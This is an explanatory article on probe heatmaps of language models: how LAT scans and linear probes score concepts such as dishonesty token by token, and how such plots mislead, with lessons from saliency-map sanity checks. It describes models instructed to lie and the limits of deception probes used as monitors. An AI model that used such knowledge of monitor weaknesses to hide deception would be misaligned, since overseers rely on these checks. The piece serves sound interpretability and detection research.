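# Probe heatmaps of language models: how they mislead by eye and how to check them

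## What a probe heatmap is and how it is computed

A probe heatmap plots estimates of how strongly a chosen concept, such as dishonesty, shows up in a language model's internal numbers as the model processes a text. The text runs along one axis, word by word, and the model's successive processing steps run along the other. The colour of each cell gives the estimate for that word and step. Researchers have drawn such plots to look for lying, immorality and emotion concepts.

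An interpretability illusion is an explanation of a model that looks convincing but does not reflect what the model computes. For example, a bright patch on a heatmap can look like bad intent when it only reflects a phrase. This may have happened in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), where an immorality indicator lit up over the words "use the gun" in an answer that refused to use it.

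### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token the model looks up a starting vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that comes up repeatedly below). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it on. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

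h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the vector for token t after layer l, a(l, t) is the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, and m(l, t) is the output of a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is called an activation. Terms vary between papers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists "hidden state", "activation vector" and "residual stream" as names for the same thing.

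Attention in these models lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so h(l, t) depends only on the text up to and including token t. This means one can run a finished answer through the model once and get the same activations the model had while writing it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) collects activations from long stretches of model reasoning this way. It also means a bright cell in a heatmap cannot be a reaction to a word further to the right. The cell may still be related to a word the model is about to write, since the model uses the last layer's activation at token t to choose token t+1.

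### The probe and its score

A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that turns an activation into one number:

s(l, t) = w_l · h(l, t) + b_l

The vector w_l holds one weight for each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds up the products. The offset b_l shifts this sum so that zero ideally falls between examples with the concept and examples without it. The result, s(l, t), is the probe score. A heatmap is a table of these scores shown as colours, often after rescaling. Each layer usually gets its own w_l because different layers may represent the same concept along different directions.

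To find w_l, a researcher collects activations from texts that show the concept and texts that do not, then uses one of several methods.

Logistic regression treats the problem as classification. It converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, divides each activation by a fixed scale and then minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the training texts, where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A falsehood that scores +3 adds about 0.05 to the total and one that scores −3 adds about 3.05, so misclassified examples affect the weights most. Activations have thousands of entries and training sets often have only hundreds of examples, so some set of weights nearly always separates the training examples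 perfectly, even if it reflects no real difference between the classes. Researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights to limit this overfitting.

The difference of class means, w_l = μ⁺ − μ⁻, requires no search. It is the mean activation over texts with the concept minus the mean over texts without it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that if the texts come in pairs that differ only in the concept, whatever the two texts share cancels out. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use a variant for 171 emotion words, subtracting the mean across all the emotions from the mean activation over stories about one emotion.

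Principal component analysis also works on pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives a set of difference vectors, and the first principal component is the direction along which they vary most. But the standard procedure first subtracts the average of these vectors, and if every difference runs from honest to dishonest, that average is the direction we want. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every second difference, so that the vectors vary along the shared direction. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "more", so they check it against labelled examples and reverse it if necessary.

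The heatmap depends on the method used to fit the probe, and no method is best everywhere. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On role-played deception that differed from the training texts, with scores averaged over each reply, logistic regression reached 0.706 and the difference of means 0.654. On arithmetic questions testing sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the difference of means did better, with 0.879 against 0.847, when both probes read only the last token. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither gap is strong evidence that one method is better.

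### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations hold just two numbers, and a researcher has two pairs of training examples at layer 2.

| | Dishonest | Honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Pair B | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The dishonest mean is (3, 2.5) and the honest mean is (1, 1.5), so the difference of class means gives w = (2, 1). The midpoint between the two means is (2, 2), where w · h = 2×2 + 1×2 = 6, so setting b = −6 makes the score zero there. The dishonest examples now score +3 and +2, and the honest examples score −2 and −3.

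Principal component analysis finds the same direction if we flip pair B's difference to (−1, −3). The two differences then average to (1, −2), and subtracting that average leaves (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Without the flip, the average is (2, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, −2) and (−1, 2), which are at right angles to the direction we want. Logistic regression with no penalty drifts toward (3, 2) instead, because the examples nearest the boundary have the most influence.

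The next example uses a four-token reply, "I never saw it", and adds separate probes for layers 1 and 3. Each cell shows the score and the activation used to compute it. Red marks +2 or more, orange +1, white 0, and blue anything negative.

| | I | never | saw | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3: w = (1, 2), b = −8 | 🟦 −2 from (2, 2) | 🟧 +1 from (3, 3) | 🟥 +4 from (4, 4) | 🟥 +3 from (3, 4) |
| Layer 2: w = (2, 1), b = −6 | 🟦 −2 from (1, 2) | 🟥 +2 from (3, 2) | 🟥 +3 from (3, 3) | 🟧 +1 from (2, 3) |
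| Layer 1: w = (1, 1), b = −3 | 🟦 −1 from (1, 1) | 🟧 +1 from (2, 2) | ⬜ 0 from (1, 2) | 🟦 −1 from (1, 1) |

The layer 2 cell for "saw" is 2×3 + 1×3 − 6 = 3. Layer 2 produced the activation (3, 3) by adding (2, 1) to the (1, 2) it received from layer 1. Replacing "it" with "him" could change only the last column. The grid is computed from twelve dot products, which don't show that the lie begins at "never" and grows stronger in later layers, even though the grid can look that way.

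### The LAT scan of 2023

The plot is modeled on the "LAT scan" of Zou and colleagues. LAT stands for linear artificial tomography, named by analogy with brain imaging. The method has three steps.

The researchers first designed a stimulus and a task. To study honesty, they took true statements about the world and placed each one in the model's reply twice, changing only the instruction before it. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest one.

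Next they collect activations. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt asks about the concept, and they normally read the activation at the prompt's last token. For a process such as lying, they read the activation at every token of the reply, because they reason that the model has to engage in the process each time it predicts a word. Formally, they cut the reply off after each token and take the activation at the last remaining token. This gives the same activations as reading every token of the complete reply, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

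The last step is to fit the linear model. They subtract the paired activations, normalise the differences, and take the first principal component, which they call the reading vector. Typically 5 to 128 examples are enough. To score a new activation, they normalise it with constants from the training data and take its dot product with the reading vector. This fits the formula above, since shifting h by a constant only changes b_l and rescaling it only changes w_l. The honesty vector separated held-out "honest" examples from "dishonest" ones with over 90% accuracy.

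For the scans, Zou and colleagues switched to texts with no instruction to be honest or dishonest. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework and what it would tell the police after killing a person. The first answer was a confession, and the second was a claim of self-defence. Each scan covers the first 40 tokens of the model's answer, with one small block for every layer at every token. The two scans differ visibly, which they took as a sign that the technique might help to detect lies.

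Within a layer, the scan applies the same reading vector at all 40 token positions, so a change of colour along a row can only come from the activations. A change of colour up a column is harder to interpret because both the activation and the probe change from layer to layer, and the probes may not share a scale.

Zou and colleagues then reduced the grid to a single strip. Their lie detector flips the sign of the honesty scores, so that a high score means dishonesty, and sums them at each token over the middle 20 layers, where the vectors had worked best. In the toy grid, where high scores already mean dishonesty, summing all three layers gives −5, +4, +7 and +3 for the four tokens. The strip is easier to print over a long text, but it hides disagreement between layers. For example, the +3 for "it" includes −1 from layer 1.

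### The same plot in 2026

The format has changed little since. In 2025, Huan and colleagues drew a full layer-by-token scan for a lying and an honest answer about artificial intelligence, using 200 pairs of prompts and principal component analysis. In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio printed a one-layer version. They took a deception pair held out of training and projected each token's activation at layer 12 onto a logistic-regression direction, with red for more deceptive and blue for more honest. The pair shares the same reply, the opening of a true fact, and differs only in whether the system prompt tells the model it is an honest or a deceptive assistant. Bajwa and Poesio coloured only the reply, because the system prompt contains the label itself. Since the replies are identical, any difference in colour between them must come from the context. They also offer an interface where users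 can paste in a conversation and have a probe score every token.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same method to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tracked emotion probes across tokens and layers, comparing prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether the user has taken 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol.

### Heatmaps and depth curves

Papers with heatmaps often also include a depth curve, which shows how accurately a probe detects a concept at each layer, measured over many texts. Like a heatmap, it has layers on one axis, but it has no token axis. Bajwa and Poesio's curve for deception stays at an AUROC of 0.996 or above from layer 11 to layer 20 and reaches 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, which is why they chose layer 12 for their token-by-token plot. *How Much is Left?* (2026) gives a depth curve for a probe that predicts the number of tokens left in a model's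 answer. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems, the probe's error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third of the network and levelled off in the upper third.

Neither plot can replace the other. A heatmap covers one text and doesn't measure accuracy, so a bright row isn't evidence that the layer reads the concept well. Multiplying w_l and b_l by ten makes every score in that row ten times larger but leaves the layer's AUROC unchanged. A high point on a depth curve guarantees nothing about an individual cell in a new text. For example, the layer 12 probes that separated Bajwa and Poesio's training-style pairs almost perfectly reached about 0.7 at best on role-played lies.

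A heatmap of one text is easiest to confuse with a grid of probe accuracies. Esakkiraja and colleagues asked how early one can predict whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, using about every fourth layer and nine positions from just before the reasoning starts to the decision. Plotted by layer and position, the results would look much like a LAT scan. But each cell would show the AUROC of its own probe over many examples, and most columns would stand for points such as "5% of the way through the reasoning" rather than words. The labels are usually enough to tell the two plots apart. A grid of accuracies has a colour bar from 0.5 to 1 and a sample size in the caption, while a heatmap of one text has a scale that runs from negative to positive and a sentence spelled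 out along the axis.

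## Stating what the heatmap is supposed to show

A bright cell in a heatmap shows one probe's score for one token at one layer. Authors usually claim more than this in the text around the plot, and it is often unclear how much more. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 185 claims in interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to assert more than the method can establish. The widest gaps, 12.4% of the total, typically came from probe results described with a word like "encodes". Language models annotated the claims, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as a sign that the findings are wrong. Many authors write "encodes" when they only mean that a probe can read the concept, but someone looking at the plot can't tell whether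 they meant more than that. It therefore helps to write down the claim before drawing the heatmap.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The toy heatmap for "I never saw it" had a red cell over "saw" at layer 2. Someone might use a cell like that to support any of the claims below. The claims are only roughly in order, since a concept can first appear at a layer even if no later layer uses it.

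| Claim about the cell | A rival explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high | This probe gives high scores to most text | Scores at the same layer on a stated set of ordinary texts |
| Dishonesty is decodable here | The probe responds to something that often accompanies dishonesty, such as denials | Accuracy on many new texts where the two come apart |
| The model computed it | The information came in with the words | The same words in contexts that make them true or false |
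| Later computation uses it | The information sits there unused | A change to the activation that alters the output more than control changes do |
| It appears here first | Earlier cells hold it in a form the probe misses | Probes fitted separately to earlier cells, and interventions there |
| The model is "thinking of" lying | The model is processing text about lying | A representation that is consistent, works across subjects and affects what the model does |

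Even the weakest claim needs a baseline. The zero point in the toy example depends on four training examples, and a text unlike any of them could score +3 for reasons unrelated to honesty. Someone else can check a claim like "higher than 95% of tokens at this layer in 500 ordinary replies."

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example of decodability, which takes many texts to establish. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that may be detecting how common a word is.

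The name of the concept may also mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception detectors when their training signal is effectively that of a lie detector. The name of Zou and colleagues' honesty probe is even less accurate, because its training texts contained only true statements, with instructions to act honest or dishonest. The most literal name for what the probe learned to detect would be "told to act dishonest".

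A probe can score high on a token even if the model hasn't computed the concept, because the token's starting vector already carries a lot of information about the word. A probe for violence might score high on "gun" before the first layer runs. The matched pair that Bajwa and Poesio plotted rules this out because the two replies are identical, but attention could still carry the word "deceptive" forward from the system prompt. The model would then have copied a label without working out that a statement deceives anyone. A better pair would make the same reply true in one case and false in the other without mentioning deception, for instance by changing whether the speaker was at the window when the car went past.

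Information can also be present without being useful to the model. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks the reader to imagine spelling a word in block letters and throwing them into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond reads it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. The reverse held in the middle layers, where replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

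Zou and colleagues found a similar split when they compared ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how happy a situation would make someone, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed the model's output. Another method subtracted the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". The resulting direction classified well and steered the output, but removing it from the activations did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

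An intervention needs controls too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to signal whether to add or subtract clock times. Switching it off made the model's answers worse, its activation contained readable information about the task, and restoring its activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But when both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, so the head was carrying over something broad about the prompt. Without this control, the head would still have seemed to signal which operation to use.

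A claim that a concept first appears at some cell implies that the concept is absent from the dark cells before it. A dark cell shows only that this probe found little, so the concept may still be there. In the counting models, for example, the middle layers mattered to the answer even though probes found little in them.

That leaves the phrase "thinking of". Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like. Readings should be correct on questions the model ought to get right (accuracy). They should be logically consistent and stay the same when a question is rephrased (coherence). One readout should work across subjects (uniformity), and the representation should affect what the model outputs (use). No single condition is enough, since many structures other than belief could pass a coherence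 test, for instance. The conditions also don't all apply to every concept. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion representations and finds the strongest evidence for use and partial support for coherence, but accuracy has no counterpart because there is no fact that a representation of fear gets right or wrong.

In everyday speech, "thinking of" something suggests still more than this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) separates what people can describe, control and deliberately reason with from the automatic processing they are unaware of. A model that reads a sentence about lying presumably has to process the concept automatically. To show that it was thinking of lying in the fuller sense, we would want to know whether it can report the concept when asked, or hold on to it while doing something else, and a heatmap doesn't show either.

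### The honesty plots of 2023

Zou and colleagues say that their reading technique alone gives evidence only of correlation, and that causal conclusions require experiments that strengthen or suppress the activity, remove it, or remove it and then restore it. They are less careful about this distinction when they discuss individual plots.

The two full scans compare a confession about copied homework with an answer to the police about a killing. The caption calls the second answer a lie, a "denial of killing a person". But the printed answer admits the killing and claims self-defence, and nothing in the prompt establishes that the claim is false. The user only says that the model killed someone and doesn't want to get caught. One can reasonably guess that the answer is a lie, but the plot can't confirm this, because the two texts also differ in topic. An honest confession to a killing that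 lit up just as brightly would count against reading the heatmap as a measure of honesty, as would a lie about homework that stayed dark. The cautious conclusion that Zou and colleagues drew from the scans is about as much as two texts can support.

They then tried the summed version of the detector on a longer story. A student who got a D- has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model answers that it would admit to the D-, adding that it may be tempting to lie and say it did better. Asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it reports a B+, calls this a lie, and explains that the grade isn't high enough to raise suspicion.

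In the honest answer, Zou and colleagues checked the probabilities the model gave to each letter at the point where it wrote "D": 11.3% for A, 11.6% for B, 37.3% for C and 39.8% for D. The model wrote D because it was the most likely letter, but the other three together had 60.2%. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of potential dishonesty that the final output hides. The second answer fits this interpretation, since the model did lie there and the detector responded more strongly.

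The direction of the error gives some support to the dishonesty reading, since A, B and C would all flatter the student and F is not among the letters. But C is also a common grade and the nearest to D, and a model that copies details imperfectly from a long prompt might produce similar numbers. Two changes to the story would help separate these explanations. If the teacher already had a copy of the grades, the student would have nothing to gain from lying, so under the dishonesty reading the probability of D should rise sharply. If the original grade were a B, the stray probability should go to A under the dishonesty reading, while a copying error could equally produce a C.

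Accepting the reading without such a test is risky because almost no bright token would count as a mistake. Bright tokens in false answers would count as detected lies, and those in true answers as lies the model nearly told. If the reading is right, the detector's score should rise, over many stories, with the probability the model gives to false answers, including in stories where the model ends up telling the truth. A flat relationship would refute the reading.

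The detector also flagged two phrases that aren't lies: "say that I did better", from the model's sentence recommending honesty, and "too high that it would raise suspicion", from its explanation of the lie. Zou and colleagues took this to mean that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves. They said this made them more confident that the vectors correspond to dishonest thought processes but also complicates lie detection, and they left a fuller evaluation to later work.

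A less interesting possibility is that the probe responds to language about lying. One could test this with a newspaper report of someone else's fraud, or a parent's explanation of why children shouldn't lie. If those passages scored as high as the model's own lies, "dishonest thought processes" would be the wrong description. A low score on a lie told in bland words would be worse for the detector than a high score on either passage.

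Zou and colleagues did run interventions. Adding the honesty vectors to the activations made the model honest in every case they tried, and subtracting them made it claim that the world's highest mountain was in the United States. This is good evidence that the direction can affect what the model writes, but it doesn't explain why "say that I did better" lit up, because adding or subtracting a vector doesn't show what caused the original activations.

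### The morality and power plots

Zou and colleagues derived the indicators for immorality and power-seeking from similar instructions. For immorality, they told the model to pretend to be a highly moral or immoral person. For power-seeking, they told it to pretend to be an ambitious, power-seeking person or a docile, power-averse one. They ran both indicators over text in which Vicuna-33B-Uncensored considers threatening or harming children with a gun for money, and both gave high readings.

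They explain that such actions involve both immorality and coercive power. That is true, but it means the example can't show that the two indicators measure different things, or that either measures more than violence. Showing that would require cases that involve mainly one of the two concepts. A candidate asking for votes seeks power without doing anything immoral, and someone who reads a friend's diary does something wrong without gaining much power. If both indicators activated for both people, or for neither, the labels would need to change.

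The 2023 plots contradict the obvious reading in only one place, the phrase "use the gun". If the immorality indicator tracked intent, it should have stayed dark when the model declined to use the gun, but it lit up. Zou and colleagues suggested that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, compared it with the flagged phrases in the honesty example, and concluded that the indicator may not reliably track intent, "if one exists".

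One could still defend the intent reading by supposing that the model was briefly tempted. But then a refusal would never count as evidence against intent, which is the same problem as with supposing that the model nearly told a lie. The phrase explanation is easier to test. If it is right, "use the gun" should light up even in instructions for starting a race, and a plan to hurt someone should light up less if it only says "do what we discussed".

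### Reasoning backwards from a bright cell

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument about brain imaging. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of what he called reverse inference. For example, researchers find that a brain area is active during a task, note that the same area was active in other studies when people experienced a reward, and conclude that the task is rewarding. One of his examples was a rat study in which researchers concluded that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine. Logically, this is affirming the consequent. "If reward, then activity" doesn't imply "if activity, then reward", because other things may activate the area too.

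Poldrack's point was that the inference can still carry some information, and that Bayes' rule tells us how much. For a heatmap it reads:

P(lie | bright) = P(bright | lie) × P(lie) / [P(bright | lie) × P(lie) + P(bright | honest) × P(honest)]

Suppose a cell is bright in 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements, and 2% of statements are lies. Out of 10,000 statements, 200 are lies, and the cell is bright in 180 of them. It is also bright in 980 of the 9,800 honest statements. So of the 1,160 statements where the cell is bright, 180 are lies, or about 16%. This is a large increase from 2%, but a statement with a bright cell is still probably honest.

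Poldrack ran this calculation on a database of 3,222 brain-imaging comparisons to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region often linked to language, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (about 19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (about 8%). Someone who thought a task was 50% likely to involve language should raise that to 69% after seeing the area active. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. In the invented heatmap example, the odds rise by a factor of 9, but the resulting probability is still low because lies are rare.

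If the cell were bright in only 1% of honest statements, a bright cell would mean a lie about 65% of the time. If other evidence already made a lie as likely as not, the original cell, when bright, would raise the probability to 90%. But the heatmap adds least where that other evidence is strongest. When the student reports a B+ and then writes that this is a lie, a reader can identify the lie without a probe. The interesting cases are the ones where the text gives nothing away, and in those cases lies are likely to be a small share of what the model writes.

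The 10% figure also has to match what the reader looked for. Someone who scans 40 tokens for any bright cell will find one far more often than someone who checks a single token chosen beforehand. If each token of an honest 40-token reply had an independent 10% chance of being bright, 98.5% of such replies would contain at least one bright token. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but one would have to measure it.

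Better numbers can show that a probe reliably indicates lying, but not that it has found the process that produces the lie. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, draws the same distinction for brain activity, and argues that many decoding studies show only that the activity reliably indicates a mental process, yet conclude that it carries the process out. Bayes' rule only helps assess the indicator. That may be enough for a monitor that flags replies for a human to read, but a claim that the model computed or used the concept needs more evidence.

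Henson (2006), in a companion to Poldrack's article, recommended starting from the theories and finding a case where they predict qualitatively different patterns of activity. The refusal containing "use the gun" is such a case, because the phrase should be dark if the probe tracks intent and bright if it tracks word association. People who make heatmaps can look for such cases deliberately.

### Looking without a hypothesis

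Heatmaps are still worth making before there is a theory to test. Probably no one would have planned an experiment on the phrase "say that I did better". Zou and colleagues noticed it because they printed the scores over the words, and an average accuracy over thousands of answers would have hidden it. Poldrack thought reverse inference was valuable as a source of hypotheses for later experiments, and he later objected to reviewers who dismissed it as a fallacy (Poldrack, 2013). Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022) defend a weak form of it as a strategy for discovery. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends that researchers test explanations against networks with random weights and report their uncertainty, exempts exploratory work from its framework.

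The exemption ends when someone offers the plot as a reason to believe something about the model. "The detector scored this phrase highly" describes the plot, but "the model considered lying here" makes a claim. So does "the detector finds dishonest thoughts", which also covers texts that nobody has plotted. Using the score to block a reply is a claim in practice, whatever the caption says. Adding "may" or "suggests" doesn't change much. Joshi and colleagues graded hedged claims by the underlying claim because they cared about what a reader skimming the paper could conclude.

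A claim needs to be tested on texts other than the one that prompted it, because it was chosen to fit that text. For the flagged phrases, one could write down the prediction that honest warnings about lying will score as high as lies, fix the probe and the layers, and then collect new examples of both. If the warnings score clearly lower, the idea that the probe responds to any talk of lying becomes less plausible, and the reading that Zou and colleagues preferred becomes more plausible.

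## What saliency maps and attention maps taught about judging by eye

Some years before the LAT scan, researchers argued over two similar kinds of plot. A saliency map colours parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photo, by their estimated influence on a model's output. An attention map shows how much weight a model gives each word when it combines information from several words. Both look like explanations, but their appearance turned out to be weak evidence that they were. The arguments also produced tests that work for probe heatmaps, although some need changes first.

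### How a saliency map is drawn

An image classifier turns an image x into a score S for each class, such as a kind of bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which tells us for each pixel how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps look grainy, so researchers devised variants that look cleaner:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
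- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two images.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a coarse grid of image features, and gives a blurry map of regions.
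- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Nobody knew the correct map for a trained network, so developers had nothing to measure these methods against. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that developers compared the methods mostly by how the maps looked.

### The sanity checks of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that if a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

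In one test, they drew a map for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights were left. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. The networks included Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photos, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks.

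In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of them. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

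Pairs of maps were compared using four measures. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two images, and the fourth compared edge directions. Comparing real maps with random noise gave values near zero on all four measures, so a high value meant that two maps were alike.

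Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed as random values replaced the network's trained weights, and guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues drew guided backpropagation maps of a bone X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's ages and for the same network with completely random weights, and the two maps are virtually indistinguishable.

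For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, provided the signs were kept. With absolute values it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the photo after several blocks had been randomized. A viewer who pays more attention to where a map is bright than to its colours would take the maps from before and after randomization for the same explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same effect in another network, VGG-19, where gradient × input showed the bird whichever layer was randomized. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the maps of a newer type of image model.

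### Why a map can look right without the model

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no model and no training, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. It also highlighted features a person would expect the classifier to use, such as the outline of a bird, and a viewer can easily take that outline as confirmation of what they expected.

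A gradient × input map can show the shape of the input even when the gradient is random, because each gradient is multiplied by its pixel's value. Suppose five pixels in a row have the values 0, 0, 9, 8 and 0, where the 9 and the 8 belong to a digit on a black background. Random gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.9 give a map of 0, 0, 4.5, −3.2 and 0. Another random set, −0.2, 0.6, −0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, gives 0, 0, −7.2, 2.4 and 0. Both maps highlight only the digit, though their values differ in sign and size. Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment on real images, with random numbers in place of the gradient, and found that the structure of the input dominated the maps, especially when most of the image was blank.

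Saliency methods that don't multiply by the input can pick up edges from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a single-layer network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows an outline even if the filter is random.

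### The reply: the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps would then agree even if the method depended heavily on the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

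They therefore designed tasks where the right map for a trained network would look different from the map for a random one. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Each picture then had two correct maps, one for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

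The last task used pairs of photos. One photo came from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone, and the label depended only on the photo from the espresso group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet18 network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps covered only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from one without the fine-tuning covered both.

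This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, that a map can't explain a model it doesn't depend on. But both methods pass on suitable tasks, so they doubt that passing tells us much about which one is better. Their evidence is example maps compared by eye, which is less of a problem here than usual because it is easy to see whether a map covers one object or two. The original finding still holds in ordinary use. When a photo has one object, nobody can tell from the guided backpropagation map alone whether the network was trained.

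Noise can also distort the measurement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM rates maps of unrelated noise as highly dissimilar, so a method that adds noise to its maps looks more sensitive to the model than it is. They also tested the methods by covering parts of an image with a blurred copy and checking whether the network's prediction changed as the map implied. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

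Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 only above layer 12, the maps still marked facial features and left out the surface of a lake, because the intact lower layers barely responded to the lake. ResNet-34 has connections that carry activations around each layer, much as the residual stream does in a language model, and its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores after a single layer was randomised. A faithful map should look much the same if the model has barely changed.

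The original tests used images, and text behaves differently. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews, then randomised its weights. The integrated gradients maps from before and after randomisation had a median similarity close to zero. Each token enters the model as a long vector, and the map adds up the scores for all its entries, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel. The vectors also lack the outlines that show through in an image's map. Multiplying by the input is therefore a smaller problem for text, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues still recommend comparing maps with and without it.

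### Does attention explain a prediction?

Words with high attention weights often seem to be the ones a person would underline. The dispute over whether they explain a model's answer began in 2019, with models simpler than today's. A recurrent network, the encoder, read a text in both directions and produced a vector h_t for every word t, influenced by the words around it. An attention layer then gave each word a weight α_t, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model computed its answer from the weighted average:

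ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

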